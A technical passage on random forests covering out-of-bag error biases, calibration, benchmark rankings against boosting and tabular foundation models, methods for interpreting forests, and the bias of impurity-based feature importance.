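An error rate $e$ estimated on $n$ rows also has a sampling error of about $\sqrt{e(1-e)/n}$. For 1,000 rows and an error rate of 24.4%, which Breiman reported for German credit applicants, this is 1.4 percentage points. If a user tries many settings and reports the lowest out-of-bag error, that figure will tend to be too low, because it is partly due to chance. A separate test set, used once at the end, avoids this bias.

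### When out-of-bag error misleads

In small tables with classes of equal size, the out-of-bag error can be too high. Suppose a table has ten defaulters and ten repayers, its features carry no information, and each tree predicts the majority class of its sample. A tree that left out a particular defaulter drew its rows from the other nine defaulters and ten repayers, so it is more likely to predict repayment. The reverse holds for each repayer. With enough trees, the out-of-bag vote is wrong for all twenty rows, giving an error of 100%, although any rule's true error on this table is 50%. Trees that use informative features are less affected, and the bias shrinks as the table grows. Drawing the same number of rows from each class for every tree removes the imbalance.

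A far more common problem is that related rows make the out-of-bag error too low. If each patient contributes five rows, then for any row a tree leaves out, there is a 98% chance (1 − 0.368⁴) that the tree's sample includes at least one of the patient's other four. The tree can then use what it learned from those rows, which it could not do for a new patient. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces a benchmark called BeyondArena, compared random splits of two grouped data sets with splits that keep each group together. Random splits changed the ranking of the models on both data sets, and on one of them, musk, they reduced the error of almost every model to zero. Out-of-bag error has the same fault because it also relies on random splits. Resampling whole groups or cross-validating by group avoids the problem.

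Time order raises a similar problem, because a tree may learn from rows recorded after the one it is predicting. *Beyond IID* gives the example of two analysts with the same table of transactions. One looks for fraud among past transactions, and can use a random split because the cases to check come from the same period as the training rows. The other wants to stop fraud as it happens, and has to test on transactions later than all the training rows. So whether the out-of-bag error is valid depends on how the forest will be used as well as on the table.

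Data preparation can also make the accuracy estimate too high. If a user balances the classes by copying rows from the rare class before training, a tree can be tested on a copy of a row it trained on. Data leakage, the use of information in training that would not be available for new cases, has the same effect.

### Can you trust a forest's probabilities?

A forest's probability for a class is the share of trees that vote for it or, in scikit-learn, the average of the class proportions in the leaves. The two agree when every leaf holds one class. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the cases that receive a probability of 20% belong to the class. The growing procedure doesn't ensure this. If a borrower's true default probability is close to zero, some trees will still vote for default by chance, and no tree can vote below zero to compensate. The forest's default probabilities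 therefore tend to be too high for very safe borrowers and, for the same reason in reverse, too low for very risky ones.

Checking calibration requires out-of-bag or test predictions, because about 63% of a forest's trees were trained on any given training row, and at full depth they reproduce its known outcome. One method is to sort the predictions into groups and compare the average prediction with the observed rate in each group. The Brier score and the log-loss each summarise the quality of the probabilities in one number. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1. The log-loss is the average of $-\ln(p)$, where $p$ is the probability given to the class that occurred. A 90% prediction has a log-loss of 0.11 if it is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. If no tree votes for the true class, the log-loss for that case is infinite unless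 the software replaces the zero probability with a small number.

Calibration methods learn a correction from predictions on rows that the trees did not use. Platt scaling fits a curve with two parameters, $a$ and $b$:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = a + b \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the forest's probability and $q$ the corrected one. Vote shares of exactly 0 or 1 must first be moved slightly inward. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher vote share never means a lower probability. Suppose four equally large groups of borrowers have vote shares of about 5%, 15%, 25% and 40%, and observed default rates of 2%, 7%, 5% and 20%. The second and third rates are in the wrong order, so the method pools them at 6%. It can fit any rising curve but needs more data than Platt scaling, or it will fit noise.

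In *Beyond IID*, recalibrating tuned models' saved predictions on data sets with three or more classes lowered log-loss for most of the models. Tree-based models improved significantly, and only two of the other models got worse. This supports calibrating a forest by default when people will read its output as a probability.

A forest can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. The usual measure of ranking is ROC AUC, the probability that a random positive case receives a higher score than a random negative one. Any correction to the scores that keeps the cases in the same order leaves ROC AUC unchanged. The best-known benchmarks score two-class problems by ROC AUC, so their rankings of models don't measure calibration on those problems.

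### How forests compare with their rivals

In 2001 Breiman compared forests with AdaBoost, a method that grows trees one after another and gives more weight to rows that earlier trees misclassified. Forests were about as accurate and suffered less when he changed some of the class labels at random. The main successor to AdaBoost is gradient boosting. Each new tree $h_m$ predicts the errors left by the sum of the earlier trees, and the program adds a small fraction $\nu$ of it:

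$$F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \nu\, h_m(x).$$

XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the standard implementations of gradient-boosted trees. In 2022 Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux found that tree-based models still outperformed neural networks on 45 medium-sized data sets. That comparison is now out of date because neural networks have changed since then.

TabArena is the main current scoreboard. Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 data sets by hand and kept 51, of which 38 are for classification and 13 for regression. They removed duplicates, artificial tasks and data for which a random split would be wrong. Training sets have between 500 and 250,000 rows. Each model receives an Elo rating, a system from chess, based on how often it beats the others. The expected chance that model A beats model B is

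$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}},$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings, so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The default forest has a fixed rating of 1000.

*TabAbax* (2026) reproduces the complete table for October 2026, which has 99 entries. The forest is rated 1138 after tuning, and 1173 when several settings are also averaged. CatBoost is rated 1361 with default settings, so it should beat the best version of the forest in about three out of four comparisons. The best boosting entry, a tuned and averaged LightGBM, is rated 1411. The leading entries, all tabular foundation models, are rated above 1900.

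### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a neural network whose developers train it once, on a vast number of tables, and then apply it unchanged to new ones. The company Neuralk-AI describes the usual recipe in *Seldon TFM family* (2026). A program generates an artificial table by drawing a random network of causes and effects, calculating values for each row and choosing some of the quantities as features and one as the outcome. The model receives the table with the outcomes of some rows hidden, predicts them, and adjusts its parameters to reduce its error. After training on many such tables, it has learned to approximate

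$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, \phi)\, p(\phi \mid D)\, d\phi.$$

$D$ stands for the labelled rows, $x^*$ for the features of a new case, $y^*$ for its outcome and $\phi$ for a process that could have generated the table. The formula averages the predictions of all such processes, weighting each by how plausible it is given the labelled rows. The user supplies the labelled rows and the new cases together, and the model predicts without further training or tuning. How well it works depends on how closely the real table resembles the artificial ones.

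On 16 November 2026, TabArena had 109 entries. LimiX-2 ranked first with a rating of about 1998, followed by Kumo-Tabular at about 1971. According to *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), the best tuned trees and conventional networks trailed even the smallest Kumo model by more than 300 points in October. A default forest would beat the leaders in fewer than one comparison in 200.

Elo is based on wins, regardless of their size, but the gap in error is also large. In the October table, the best method for each data set had, on average, 28% less error than the default forest and 23% less than the tuned and averaged forest. If error is measured as one minus the ROC AUC, a 28% reduction would raise an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.86.

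### Do the rankings carry over to other tables?

*OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares eight untuned models on 3,030 data sets assembled with the help of a language model. The models included boosting, neural networks and an early-2025 version of the foundation model TabPFN, but no random forest. On the 1,815 data sets small enough for TabPFN, the best boosting model came first on 31.6%, the best network on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%. Boosting tended to win on tables with skewed features, TabPFN on smaller tables (2,773 rows on average) and networks on larger tables with more categories. On random subsets of fewer than 50 data sets, the ranking of the models changed from one subset to the next.

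That last result is a reason to be cautious about small gaps on TabArena's 51 data sets. It doesn't cast doubt on the forest's position, because the gaps there are hundreds of points wide. The near-tie also doesn't apply to the current leaders, since newer foundation models are much stronger than the TabPFN version in the study.

The BeyondArena board in *Beyond IID* uses harder data. Of its 142 data sets, 103 allow random splits, 21 require tests on later rows and 18 require tests on unseen groups. Some have more than a million rows. Default XGBoost is rated 1000 on this board. The next table combines the ratings from both boards with the training and prediction times from *Beyond IID*, in seconds per 1,000 rows. The two rating columns have different zero points, so ratings can only be compared within a column. Networks and foundation models ran on GPUs, and the others ran on CPUs.

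| Model | TabArena | BeyondArena | Training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, tuned and averaged | 988 | 889 | 204 | 0.90 |
| Random forest, default | 1000 | 875 | 9.8 | 0.69 |
| Random forest, tuned and averaged | 1173 | 962 | 144 | 1.47 |
| XGBoost, default | 1209 | 1000 | 6.6 | 1.35 |
| CatBoost, default | 1361 | 1139 | 14 | 0.17 |
| LightGBM, tuned and averaged | 1411 | 1188 | 163 | 2.42 |
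| RealMLP (neural network), tuned and averaged | 1476 | 1283 | 1,317 | 14.5 |
| TabICLv2 (foundation model), default | 1561 | 1205 | 11 | 2.42 |
| TabPFN-2.6 (foundation model), default | 1577 | 1224 | 25 | 2.39 |

On the harder data, even a tuned linear model slightly outperforms the default forest. The three foundation models in the original study did worse than tuned conventional models when the training table had more than 100,000 rows or the test cases came from unseen groups. Time order made little difference after accounting for size. By October 2026, newer foundation models led BeyondArena in both classification and regression, according to the tables in *TabAbax*, and the default forest was still at about 873.

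Whether the forest predicts faster than CatBoost depends on the benchmark. In the original TabArena study, the default forest took 0.43 seconds to train and 0.05 seconds to predict per 1,000 rows, against 6.83 and 0.08 for the default CatBoost. On BeyondArena, which uses different data and more cross-validation on small tables, CatBoost took longer to train but predicted four times as fast as the forest. Prediction times for foundation models vary widely, from less than 0.1 to more than 8 seconds per 1,000 rows among the ten best on TabArena. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) lists 1.94 seconds for training and 0.59 for prediction for EXAONE-Tabular, a strong model with a rating of 1747.

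### Where a forest remains a reasonable choice

A forest is no longer a good first choice if accuracy is all that matters, though there are other reasons to use one. CatBoost with default settings is as easy to run and tends to be more accurate, and a current foundation model will usually do better still.

One practical advantage of a forest is that it is self-contained. It is a fixed list of thresholds and leaf values, which anyone with the file can run on an ordinary computer. A foundation model needs the labelled rows, or a stored version of them, for every prediction, which can be awkward when those rows are medical records. Some foundation models also have restrictive licences. The larger of Neuralk-AI's two downloadable models is limited to non-commercial research and evaluation, though the smaller one allows internal business use. Boosted trees share most of the forest's practical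 advantages, but they lack its out-of-bag error, and their accuracy also depends on the number of trees and the fraction $\nu$.

Auditors also have to consider prediction speed, because post-hoc explanations require running the model many times. An effect curve with 50 points on 10,000 rows takes 500,000 predictions. At the speeds in the table, that is about a minute and a half for CatBoost, 6 minutes for a default forest, 20 minutes for TabPFN-2.6 and two hours for the averaged RealMLP.

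Benchmarks do not yet show which model to choose for grouped data. *Beyond IID* compared 351 pairs of model configurations on its 18 grouped data sets, and only 18 pairs differed significantly. A user who has such data, or who already has a forest in use, should compare the forest with a default CatBoost and a foundation model on the same splits of their own table, and look at the difference on each split. If the forest does worse by less than the results vary between splits, accuracy gives little reason to replace it.

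## Why a forest is hard to read, and what can be read from it directly

Each rule in a forest is as readable as a rule in a single tree, but a forest has far too many rules to read. With a training table of 10,000 rows and a noisy numerical outcome, each bootstrap sample contains about 6,320 different rows, and a fully grown tree gives nearly every one its own leaf. A forest of 500 such trees has about 3.2 million leaves, each with its own rule. Printed one rule per line, at 50 lines a page, they would fill about 63,000 pages.

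A single prediction uses fewer rules, but still too many to follow. In a tree with 6,320 leaves, a case passes through at least 12 or 13 splits on average to reach a leaf, so a prediction from 500 trees uses more than 6,000 splits. Each feature is also split at many different thresholds. With ten features, each accounts on average for about 630 splits in one tree and 316,000 in the forest, so no single threshold shows how income affects the prediction. Studying a few trees closely helps little, because a new random seed changes every tree even when the forest's predictions stay nearly the same. Breiman called a forest "impenetrable as far as simple interpretations of its mechanism go".

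### Which training rows a prediction comes from

It is possible, however, to read off exactly how much weight a prediction gives to each training outcome. For tree $b$, let $c_{ib}$ be the number of copies of row $i$ in the bootstrap sample, and let $n_b(x)$ be the number of sampled rows, copies included, in the leaf that a new case $x$ reaches. The tree predicts the average outcome in that leaf, so row $i$ has weight $c_{ib}/n_b(x)$ if it is in the leaf and 0 otherwise. Averaging over all $B$ trees and swapping the order of the two sums gives

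$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\, y_i, \qquad w_i(x) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{c_{ib}\,\mathbf{1}[\,i \text{ shares the leaf of } x \text{ in tree } b\,]}{n_b(x)}.$$

The weights are never negative and always sum to 1. In classification, with outcomes coded 0 and 1, the weighted sum of the outcomes is the forest's probability for class 1.

Trees 1 and 2 from the loan table make a forest, both grown on all eight loans without resampling. They gave different predictions for an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 7. Tree 1 puts the applicant in a leaf with loans A, C and D, and Tree 2 in a leaf with loans B, E, G and H.

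| Loan | Default | Weight in Tree 1 | Weight in Tree 2 | Weight in the forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, D | 1 | 1/3 each | 0 | 1/6 each |
| B, E, G, H | 0 | 0 | 1/4 each | 1/8 each |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The forest's default probability is 3 × 1/6 = 50%. A loan officer can see that this figure combines three small borrowers who defaulted with four low-debt borrowers who repaid, and can judge which group the applicant resembles.

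Koster and Krüger (2024), in *Simplifying Random Forests' Probabilistic Forecasts*, applied the idea to German salary records from 2015 to 2019. For a 47-year-old man who lived alone and worked in finance, the forest predicted €84,705, using 171 training rows with non-zero weight. The five largest weights added up to 0.47. With those weights rescaled to sum to 1, the five rows gave a prediction of €84,184. The man earned €83,279. Three of the five rows were his own salaries from earlier years. An auditor could learn from this that the forest predicts partly from people's own earlier salaries, so its out-of-bag error would be too low for people who are not in the training data.

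Koster and Krüger also tested the shortcut on 18 data sets. With only the 20 largest weights per prediction, median performance matched the full forest's for predicted distributions and was slightly better for predicted averages. With three or five weights, accuracy sometimes fell considerably. They attribute the good results to dropping the many small weights, which removes noise.

The weights do not show which features put a row in the same leaf as the new case. They also don't show what the prediction would be without that row, because, as O'Connell notes, the outcomes help decide where the trees split. For example, F has no weight in the applicant's prediction, but removing F from the table would change the tree and possibly the prediction.

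### Proximities

Breiman introduced a simpler measure of similarity. The proximity of two rows is the share of trees in which they end up in the same leaf. Two loans can have a high proximity despite different incomes if the difference hardly matters for predicting default. Researchers use proximities to fill in missing values, draw maps of a data set, and find outliers, which have low proximities to other rows of their own class.

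Proximities resemble the weights above, but they do not reproduce the forest's predictions because they are not divided by leaf size. In the two-tree forest, the applicant has a proximity of 1/2 to every loan except F. Weighting those seven loans equally gives a default probability of 3/7, or 43%, instead of the forest's 50%.

A more serious problem is that a fully grown tree always separates the training rows of different classes that it learned from, so the proximities make the classes look too distinct. Rhodes, Cutler and Moon (2022), in *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities*, showed this on sonar readings, where the forest's out-of-bag error was 16.9%. A vote weighted by the original proximities was wrong on only about 2% of the training rows, and a map drawn from those proximities showed two almost cleanly separated classes.

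Their remedy, RF-GAP, applies the weight formula to each training row but averages only over the trees that left that row out. Weighting the training labels by these proximities reproduces the out-of-bag prediction exactly. In the four-tree forest from the previous section, two trees left out loan B. One puts B in a leaf with A, A, C and D, and the other puts it in a leaf with A, A, D and D. B's RF-GAP proximities are therefore 0.5 to A, 0.375 to D and 0.125 to C. All three defaulted, which is why the forest misclassifies B.

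On 19 data sets, RF-GAP matched the out-of-bag error to within 0.8 percentage points, and random tie-breaking caused the differences. It also filled in missing values more accurately than the older proximity definitions on every table tested, when at most half the values were missing. *The Generalized Proximity Forest* (2025) extends RF-GAP to forests for time series.

Computing proximities used to be slow because 100,000 rows form five billion pairs. Aumon, Wolf and colleagues (2026) showed in *Revisiting Forest Proximities via Sparse Leaf-Incidence Kernels* that most definitions of proximity differ only in how they weight shared leaves. Their program stores each row as a list of the leaves it reaches, one per tree, and computes proximities only for pairs of rows that share a leaf. Time and memory then grow almost in proportion to the number of rows, and an ordinary processor can handle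 hundreds of thousands of rows.

### Surrogate trees

People who want a compact description of the whole forest often use a surrogate model, a readable model trained on the forest's predictions in place of the real outcomes. The usual choice is a small decision tree. Its fidelity measures how closely it follows the forest. For classes, fidelity is the share of cases on which the two agree. For numbers or probabilities, it is commonly

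$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (f_i - g_i)^2}{\sum_i (f_i - \bar{f})^2},$$

where $f_i$ is the forest's prediction for row $i$, $g_i$ is the surrogate's and $\bar{f}$ is the forest's average prediction.

The four-tree forest gives loans A to H default probabilities of 1, 0.5, 1, 0.75, 0.25, 0.5, 0 and 0. A surrogate with the single question "income ≤ 37.5" predicts 0.81 on one side and 0.19 on the other. Its squared differences from the forest's probabilities add up to 0.344, compared with 1.125 for a constant prediction, so its fidelity is 1 − 0.344/1.125 = 69%. A surrogate that asks only "debt ≤ 8.5" has the same fidelity. The first surrogate suggests that the forest decides by income and the second that it decides by debt, but the forest uses each feature in two of its four trees.

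A surrogate's fidelity to the forest should be measured on rows that neither model was trained on, because the forest's predictions for its own training rows are close to memorised outcomes. A report should also give the surrogate's accuracy on real outcomes, because a surrogate can copy the forest's mistakes.

*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve ways of replacing a forest with something smaller, on 67 real tables and 11 simulations. SLIM, a shallow tree with a separate linear formula in each leaf, matched the forest's predictions most closely on 23 of the 28 real regression tables. A plain linear model was among the three closest on 14. On the 39 classification tables, inTrees, a rule-extraction method, had the best average rank, but an ordinary surrogate tree did best among the largest tables.

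Most of the replacements were small. In the simulations, the most compact kind of tree made two to five decisions, and ordinary surrogate trees made fewer than ten. Another method uses the forest's most typical tree whole, and that tree made up to 671 decisions. However, Mairhöfer and colleagues stopped splitting any node of the forest that held less than about 10% of the rows, so fully grown forests are probably harder to imitate.

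Their simulations also confirm that a surrogate can match a forest's predictions while relying on different features. In one simulation, the class was positive when exactly one of two yes/no features was 1, and the method that best matched the forest's predictions relied on noticeably different features from the forest. In a regression simulation with 92 useless features, a linear surrogate used all the relevant features but also about 24% of the useless ones. An auditor who assumed that the forest used the same features as such a surrogate would report the wrong ones.

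### Extracting rules

Every path from the root to a leaf is a rule, so a program can also search the forest for a few rules that account for most of its predictive accuracy. InTrees records each rule's error on the training outcomes, the share of rows it covers and its number of conditions. It deletes conditions that add nothing, then builds an ordered list by repeatedly picking the rule with the lowest error and removing the rows that rule covers. It breaks ties in favour of wider coverage, then fewer conditions. A new case gets the prediction of the first rule in the list that it satisfies.

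In the two-tree forest, the rules "if income is above 37.5, the borrower repays" and "if debt is at most 8.5, the borrower repays" tie for first because each covers four loans without an error. If inTrees picks the income rule, the next rule is "if income is at most 37.5 and debt is above 6.5, the borrower defaults", and a fallback answer of "repays" covers loan B. The result is Tree 1 written as a list. The rules come from the forest, but inTrees chooses them by how well they fit the real outcomes, so the list may not agree with the forest's predictions.

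Bénard, Biau and colleagues designed *SIRUS* (2019) to produce rules that change little when the data change slightly. It grows a forest that can split each feature only at a few fixed points, typically those that divide its values into ten equal groups. Different trees then often contain identical paths, and SIRUS keeps the most frequent ones as rules. Each rule gives one probability if its conditions hold and another if they do not, and the model averages the probabilities from all its rules.

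SIRUS produced seven rules from the records of 887 Titanic passengers. The first gives a survival rate of 19% for men and 74% for everyone else. When Bénard and colleagues repeated the procedure on overlapping parts of the data, five or six rules were typically the same each time. The rules had an AUC of 0.83, lower than the 0.87 of a random forest that needed about 10,000 operations per prediction.

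The simple average also distorts the probabilities. For a woman travelling alone in first class on a £50 ticket, the seven rules give 74%, 56%, 95%, 50%, 35%, 64% and 72%, which average 64%. Yet 95% of the women in first and second class survived, as the third rule shows. No passenger can score above 66% or below 22%. AUC doesn't reveal this distortion because it measures only ranking.

*Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (2020) presents a rule-extraction method for regression that was about as accurate as other rule methods and produced shorter, more stable lists of rules. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports that using ten rules extracted from boosted trees, instead of the full model, reduced $R^2$ by a median of about 10% of the original value.

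These tools have two practical problems in an audit. SIRUS grows its own forest, so its rules describe a different model from the one being audited, even when it learns from that model's predictions. Also, CRAN, the main archive of R packages, withdrew the inTrees and SIRUS packages in January 2026 over unresolved technical issues. Old versions are still available, but auditors should record which one they used.

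### One tree that is exactly equivalent

A surrogate is approximate, but it is also possible to build a single tree that predicts the same class as the forest for every possible case. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, call the smallest such tree a born-again tree. Their program collects every threshold in the forest. Together the thresholds cut the range of possible cases into a grid of cells, and the forest's prediction is constant within each cell. The program then looks for the smallest tree that separates cells of different classes. A region whose cells all have the same class needs no question. For any other region, the required depth is

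$$\Phi(R) = 1 + \min_{\text{splits}} \max\{\Phi(R_{\text{left}}), \Phi(R_{\text{right}})\}.$$

The first three trees in the previous section's table predict default if income ≤ 37.5, if debt > 10 and if income ≤ 42.5, respectively. Their thresholds divide borrowers into six cells, three income ranges by two debt ranges. The majority vote of these one-split trees is equivalent to a single tree with three splits and four leaves. That tree first splits on debt, then predicts default for incomes up to 42.5 if debt exceeds 10 and up to 37.5 otherwise.

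A single tree that exactly matches a forest's predictions quickly becomes large. Vidal and colleagues proved that finding the smallest such tree is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They tested six real data sets using forests of only ten trees, each at most three questions deep, with about 51 leaves in total. The equivalent trees had 227 leaves on average when the program minimised leaves and 567 when it minimised depth. For a breast cancer table, a forest with 61 leaves became a tree with at least 890, which took 23 minutes to find.

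Many of the extra leaves cover cases that the training data do not contain, including impossible ones such as pregnant men. Removing every split with no training rows on one side reduced the average to 33 leaves, while accuracy on new cases fell from 80.4% to 80.3%. The pruned tree is no longer exactly equivalent to the forest and may make different predictions for unusual cases. These forests were also about 60,000 times smaller than the 500-tree forest at the start of this section, so the method is useful only for forests much smaller than ordinary ones.

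Born-again trees also preserve only the predicted class, not the vote shares. Newer methods keep several trees but simplify them. *Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) removes trees from a boosted model without changing any predicted class. *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) rewrites each tree in its smallest equivalent form, which also preserves the probabilities. This cut the number of leaves by more than 15% in many small boosted models, which helps with computation, but the models are still too big to read.

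### Explain the forest, or use a readable model?

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that are readable from the start, instead of black boxes that are explained afterward. Rudin points out that an explanation must be wrong for some cases, since a perfectly faithful one would be the model itself, and that the people affected can't tell when it is wrong. The born-again trees illustrate the problem, because their description of a forest is either exact and enormous or short and slightly wrong. The paper also denies that readable models are usually less accurate on tables with meaningful features.

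Breiman's Rashomon effect supports the second point, because if thousands of different models predict almost equally well, one of them may well be simple. McTavish and colleagues, who include Rudin, write that simple models are most likely to compete with black boxes on such tables. But the effect also weakens the case for readable models, because a readable tree is only one of many that fit, and retraining may produce a different one.

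The opposing view is that black boxes are somewhat more accurate and that explanations lose little. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box had an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per feature and so can be read from plots. The paper also turned explanations back into predictions to measure the loss, which was 1–2% of $R^2$ at the levels of correlation between features that are typical of tables. This average loss is small, but an individual can still receive a wrong explanation, which is what Rudin objects to.

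Other comparisons also find modest gaps in accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes 16 drug-research tasks on which combined models were only somewhat more accurate than single trees and rule lists. It also describes a study of public policy data that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. In that study, readable models were not inherently more explainable; a short formula, for example, can still be hard for its users to understand.

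How much accuracy is lost by using a readable model also depends on which one is chosen. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 kinds on 216 real tables. In regression, the best performers were explainable boosting machines, which build an additive model's curves from many small trees, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Comparing a forest with a single tree therefore overstates that loss.

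The difference in accuracy between a forest and an additive model depends on the table and is easy to measure. Anyone who plans to use a forest for decisions about people should train an additive model on the same rows and test both on the same splits. If the difference is no larger than the variation between splits, the additive model is the better choice, because its owner can show each person the exact calculation behind the decision. If the forest is clearly better, its owner can state how many errors it avoids and weigh them against the risk of wrong explanations.

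## Ranking features by impurity reduction

Most people who use a forest never look for a readable substitute. They look at a ranking of its features, and the cheapest ranking comes from numbers that the program already calculated while growing the trees. Every split lowers impurity by some amount, so the program can add up these amounts for each feature. The total is the feature's impurity importance, also known as Gini importance or mean decrease in impurity. For feature $j$ in a forest of $B$ trees,

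$$\text{Imp}(j) = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \; \sum_{t \in S_b(j)} \frac{n_t}{n}\, \Delta_t,$$

where $S_b(j)$ is the set of nodes that tree $b$ splits on feature $j$, $n_t$ is the number of sampled rows in node $t$, $n$ is the size of the tree's sample, and $\Delta_t$ is the drop in impurity at that node. The factor $n_t/n$ gives less weight to splits that few rows reach.

### Impurity importance on the eight loans

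Tree 1's split on income lowers the Gini index by 0.281. Its split on debt lowers the index for the four low earners from 0.375 to 0, but only half of the loans reach that split, so debt's reduction is weighted to half of 0.375, or 0.188. In Tree 2 the two features swap places.

| | Income | Debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.469 |
| Tree 2 | 0.188 | 0.281 | 0.469 |
| Average | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.469 |

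Each row adds up to 0.469, the Gini index at the root. The drops add up to the root's Gini index in every tree with pure leaves, because each drop is the impurity before a split minus the impurity after it, and the intermediate values cancel. Packages scale the totals differently. Scikit-learn divides by the sum, so Tree 1 gives income 60% and debt 40%. R's randomForest weights each drop by the number of rows instead of the share of rows, so the same tree gives 2.25 and 1.5.

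The two trees fit the loans equally well. The scores differ only because a random tie-break determined the order of the splits.

A feature that a tree splits on later can get a higher score than the one it splits on first. Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, analyses an outcome that is the product of several features. For example, if the outcome is $4x_1x_2$ and both features are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a first split on $x_1$ lowers the variance by 0.25. Splitting both halves on $x_2$ lowers it by another 0.31, because $x_2$ has a larger effect where $x_1$ is large. A tree that starts with $x_2$ gives the opposite ranking, although the two features play identical roles.

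Averaging over many trees evens out such accidents, but slowly. Porvatov, Dukhovny and Lange (2026), in *How Many Trees in a Random Forest?*, note that importance scores generally need many more trees to settle than accuracy does. They suggest tuning the forest for accuracy first and then adding trees until the scores stop changing. Breiman sometimes grew 5,000 trees to get stable scores.

### What the score measures in ideal conditions

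Breiman introduced the score without a theory of what it estimates. Louppe and colleagues developed an initial one in 2013 for categorical features, unlimited data and trees that choose their splitting features completely at random. Under these conditions, an irrelevant feature scores zero, and adding irrelevant features does not change the scores of the others. *Understanding Random Forests* extends the zero-score result to other impurity measures, but notes that a relevant feature may also score zero without further conditions.

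Scornet proved that, in the trees people use in practice, each feature's score approaches the variance of its own effect as the table grows. The proof assumes that the features are independent and that the outcome is a sum of separate effects, one per feature, plus noise. If the outcome is $3x_1 + x_2$ plus noise, with both features spread evenly between 0 and 1, the scores approach 9/12 = 0.75 and 1/12 = 0.083, so a feature with three times the effect scores nine times as high.

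The theorem requires trees of limited depth, with many rows in each leaf. In fully grown trees, the scores add up to the variance of the signal plus the variance of the noise. If the two variances are equal, half of the total comes from noise. Scornet concludes that nobody should calculate impurity importance from fully grown trees, which are the usual default for classification.

When features interact or depend on each other, there is no single correct way to divide the variance among them, so theory provides no correct value to compare the score with.

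### Why useless features can score highly

In real tables, useless features score above zero, and some score far higher than others, partly because they allow more splits. Suppose someone adds two useless columns to the loan table, a yes/no column with four loans on each side and a column with a different random number for each loan. The yes/no column allows only one split, which lowers the Gini index by 0.067 on average over all the ways the three defaults could fall. The random numbers allow seven splits, and the program keeps the best one, which lowers the index by 0.169 on average, about two and a half times as much.

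The effect is stronger for unordered categories. Twenty categories can be split into two groups in 524,287 ways. The sorting shortcut described earlier avoids trying them all but still finds the best one, so it does not reduce the bias.

The other reason is that the program measures each drop on the same rows it used to choose the split. On those rows a drop can never be negative, so every split on a useless feature adds to its score. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the extreme case, in which every feature is useless and the trees grow to full size. The scores still add up to the entire variance of the outcome, as they would if the features explained everything.

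Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2023) make the same point with an equation in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability*. They prove that a feature's impurity importance in one tree, divided by the variance of the outcome, equals the share of that variance that the feature's splits explain in the tree's own training rows. Tree 1's 60% for income and 40% for debt are such shares. Like the tree's perfect fit, they are therefore poor evidence of how well the features predict new rows.

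Li and colleagues also calculated how large the effect can be. Let $m$ be the smallest number of rows allowed in a leaf, $d$ the greatest depth of a tree, $n$ the number of rows and $p$ the number of features. If the useless features are independent of the useful ones, the expected total importance of all useless features in a tree is at most

$$C\,\frac{d \log(np)}{m},$$

where $C$ is a constant. Doubling the minimum leaf size halves this limit. They expect the total to be very small once $m$ exceeds about $\sqrt{n}$, which is 100 rows in a table of 10,000. They also measured the effect on simulated tables of 200 rows, where the scores of useless features fell sharply as the minimum leaf size rose from 1 to 50.

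### The experiment that exposed the bias

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) gave the best-known demonstration in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*. They generated tables of 120 rows with a yes/no outcome and five features. One feature was a continuous number, and the others were unordered categories with 2, 4, 10 and 20 values. In the first part of the study, all five features were unrelated to the outcome, so a sound measure should have given them similar average scores. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times with the randomForest package. The average Gini importance was much higher for the continuous feature and the features with many categories.

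Permutation importance, the rise in error when a feature's values are shuffled, averaged close to zero for all five features, as it should, but varied most from run to run for the 20-category feature. In any single analysis, that feature's importance could therefore be well above or below zero by chance.

In the second part, the two-category feature influenced the outcome. At the strongest setting, the outcome was positive for 30% of one group and 70% of the other. The Gini importance of this feature was only slightly higher than when it was noise, and the useless features with many values still scored higher. Permutation importance did better, by an amount that depended on how the program had grown the forest. The next table gives the share of runs in which the informative feature had the highest permutation importance. The cforest program, described below, chooses splitting features by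 a statistical test.

| Positive outcomes in the two groups | randomForest | cforest, rows drawn without replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 19% | 37% |
| 40% and 60% | 41% | 73% |
| 35% and 65% | 70% | 94% |
| 30% and 70% | 93% | 99% |

With the weakest signal, randomForest did no better than picking one of the five features at random, which would succeed 20% of the time.

The bias toward many-valued features also reduced accuracy. At the strongest setting, randomForest misclassified 40.3% of new cases and cforest 33.8%, while the best possible rule would misclassify 30%.

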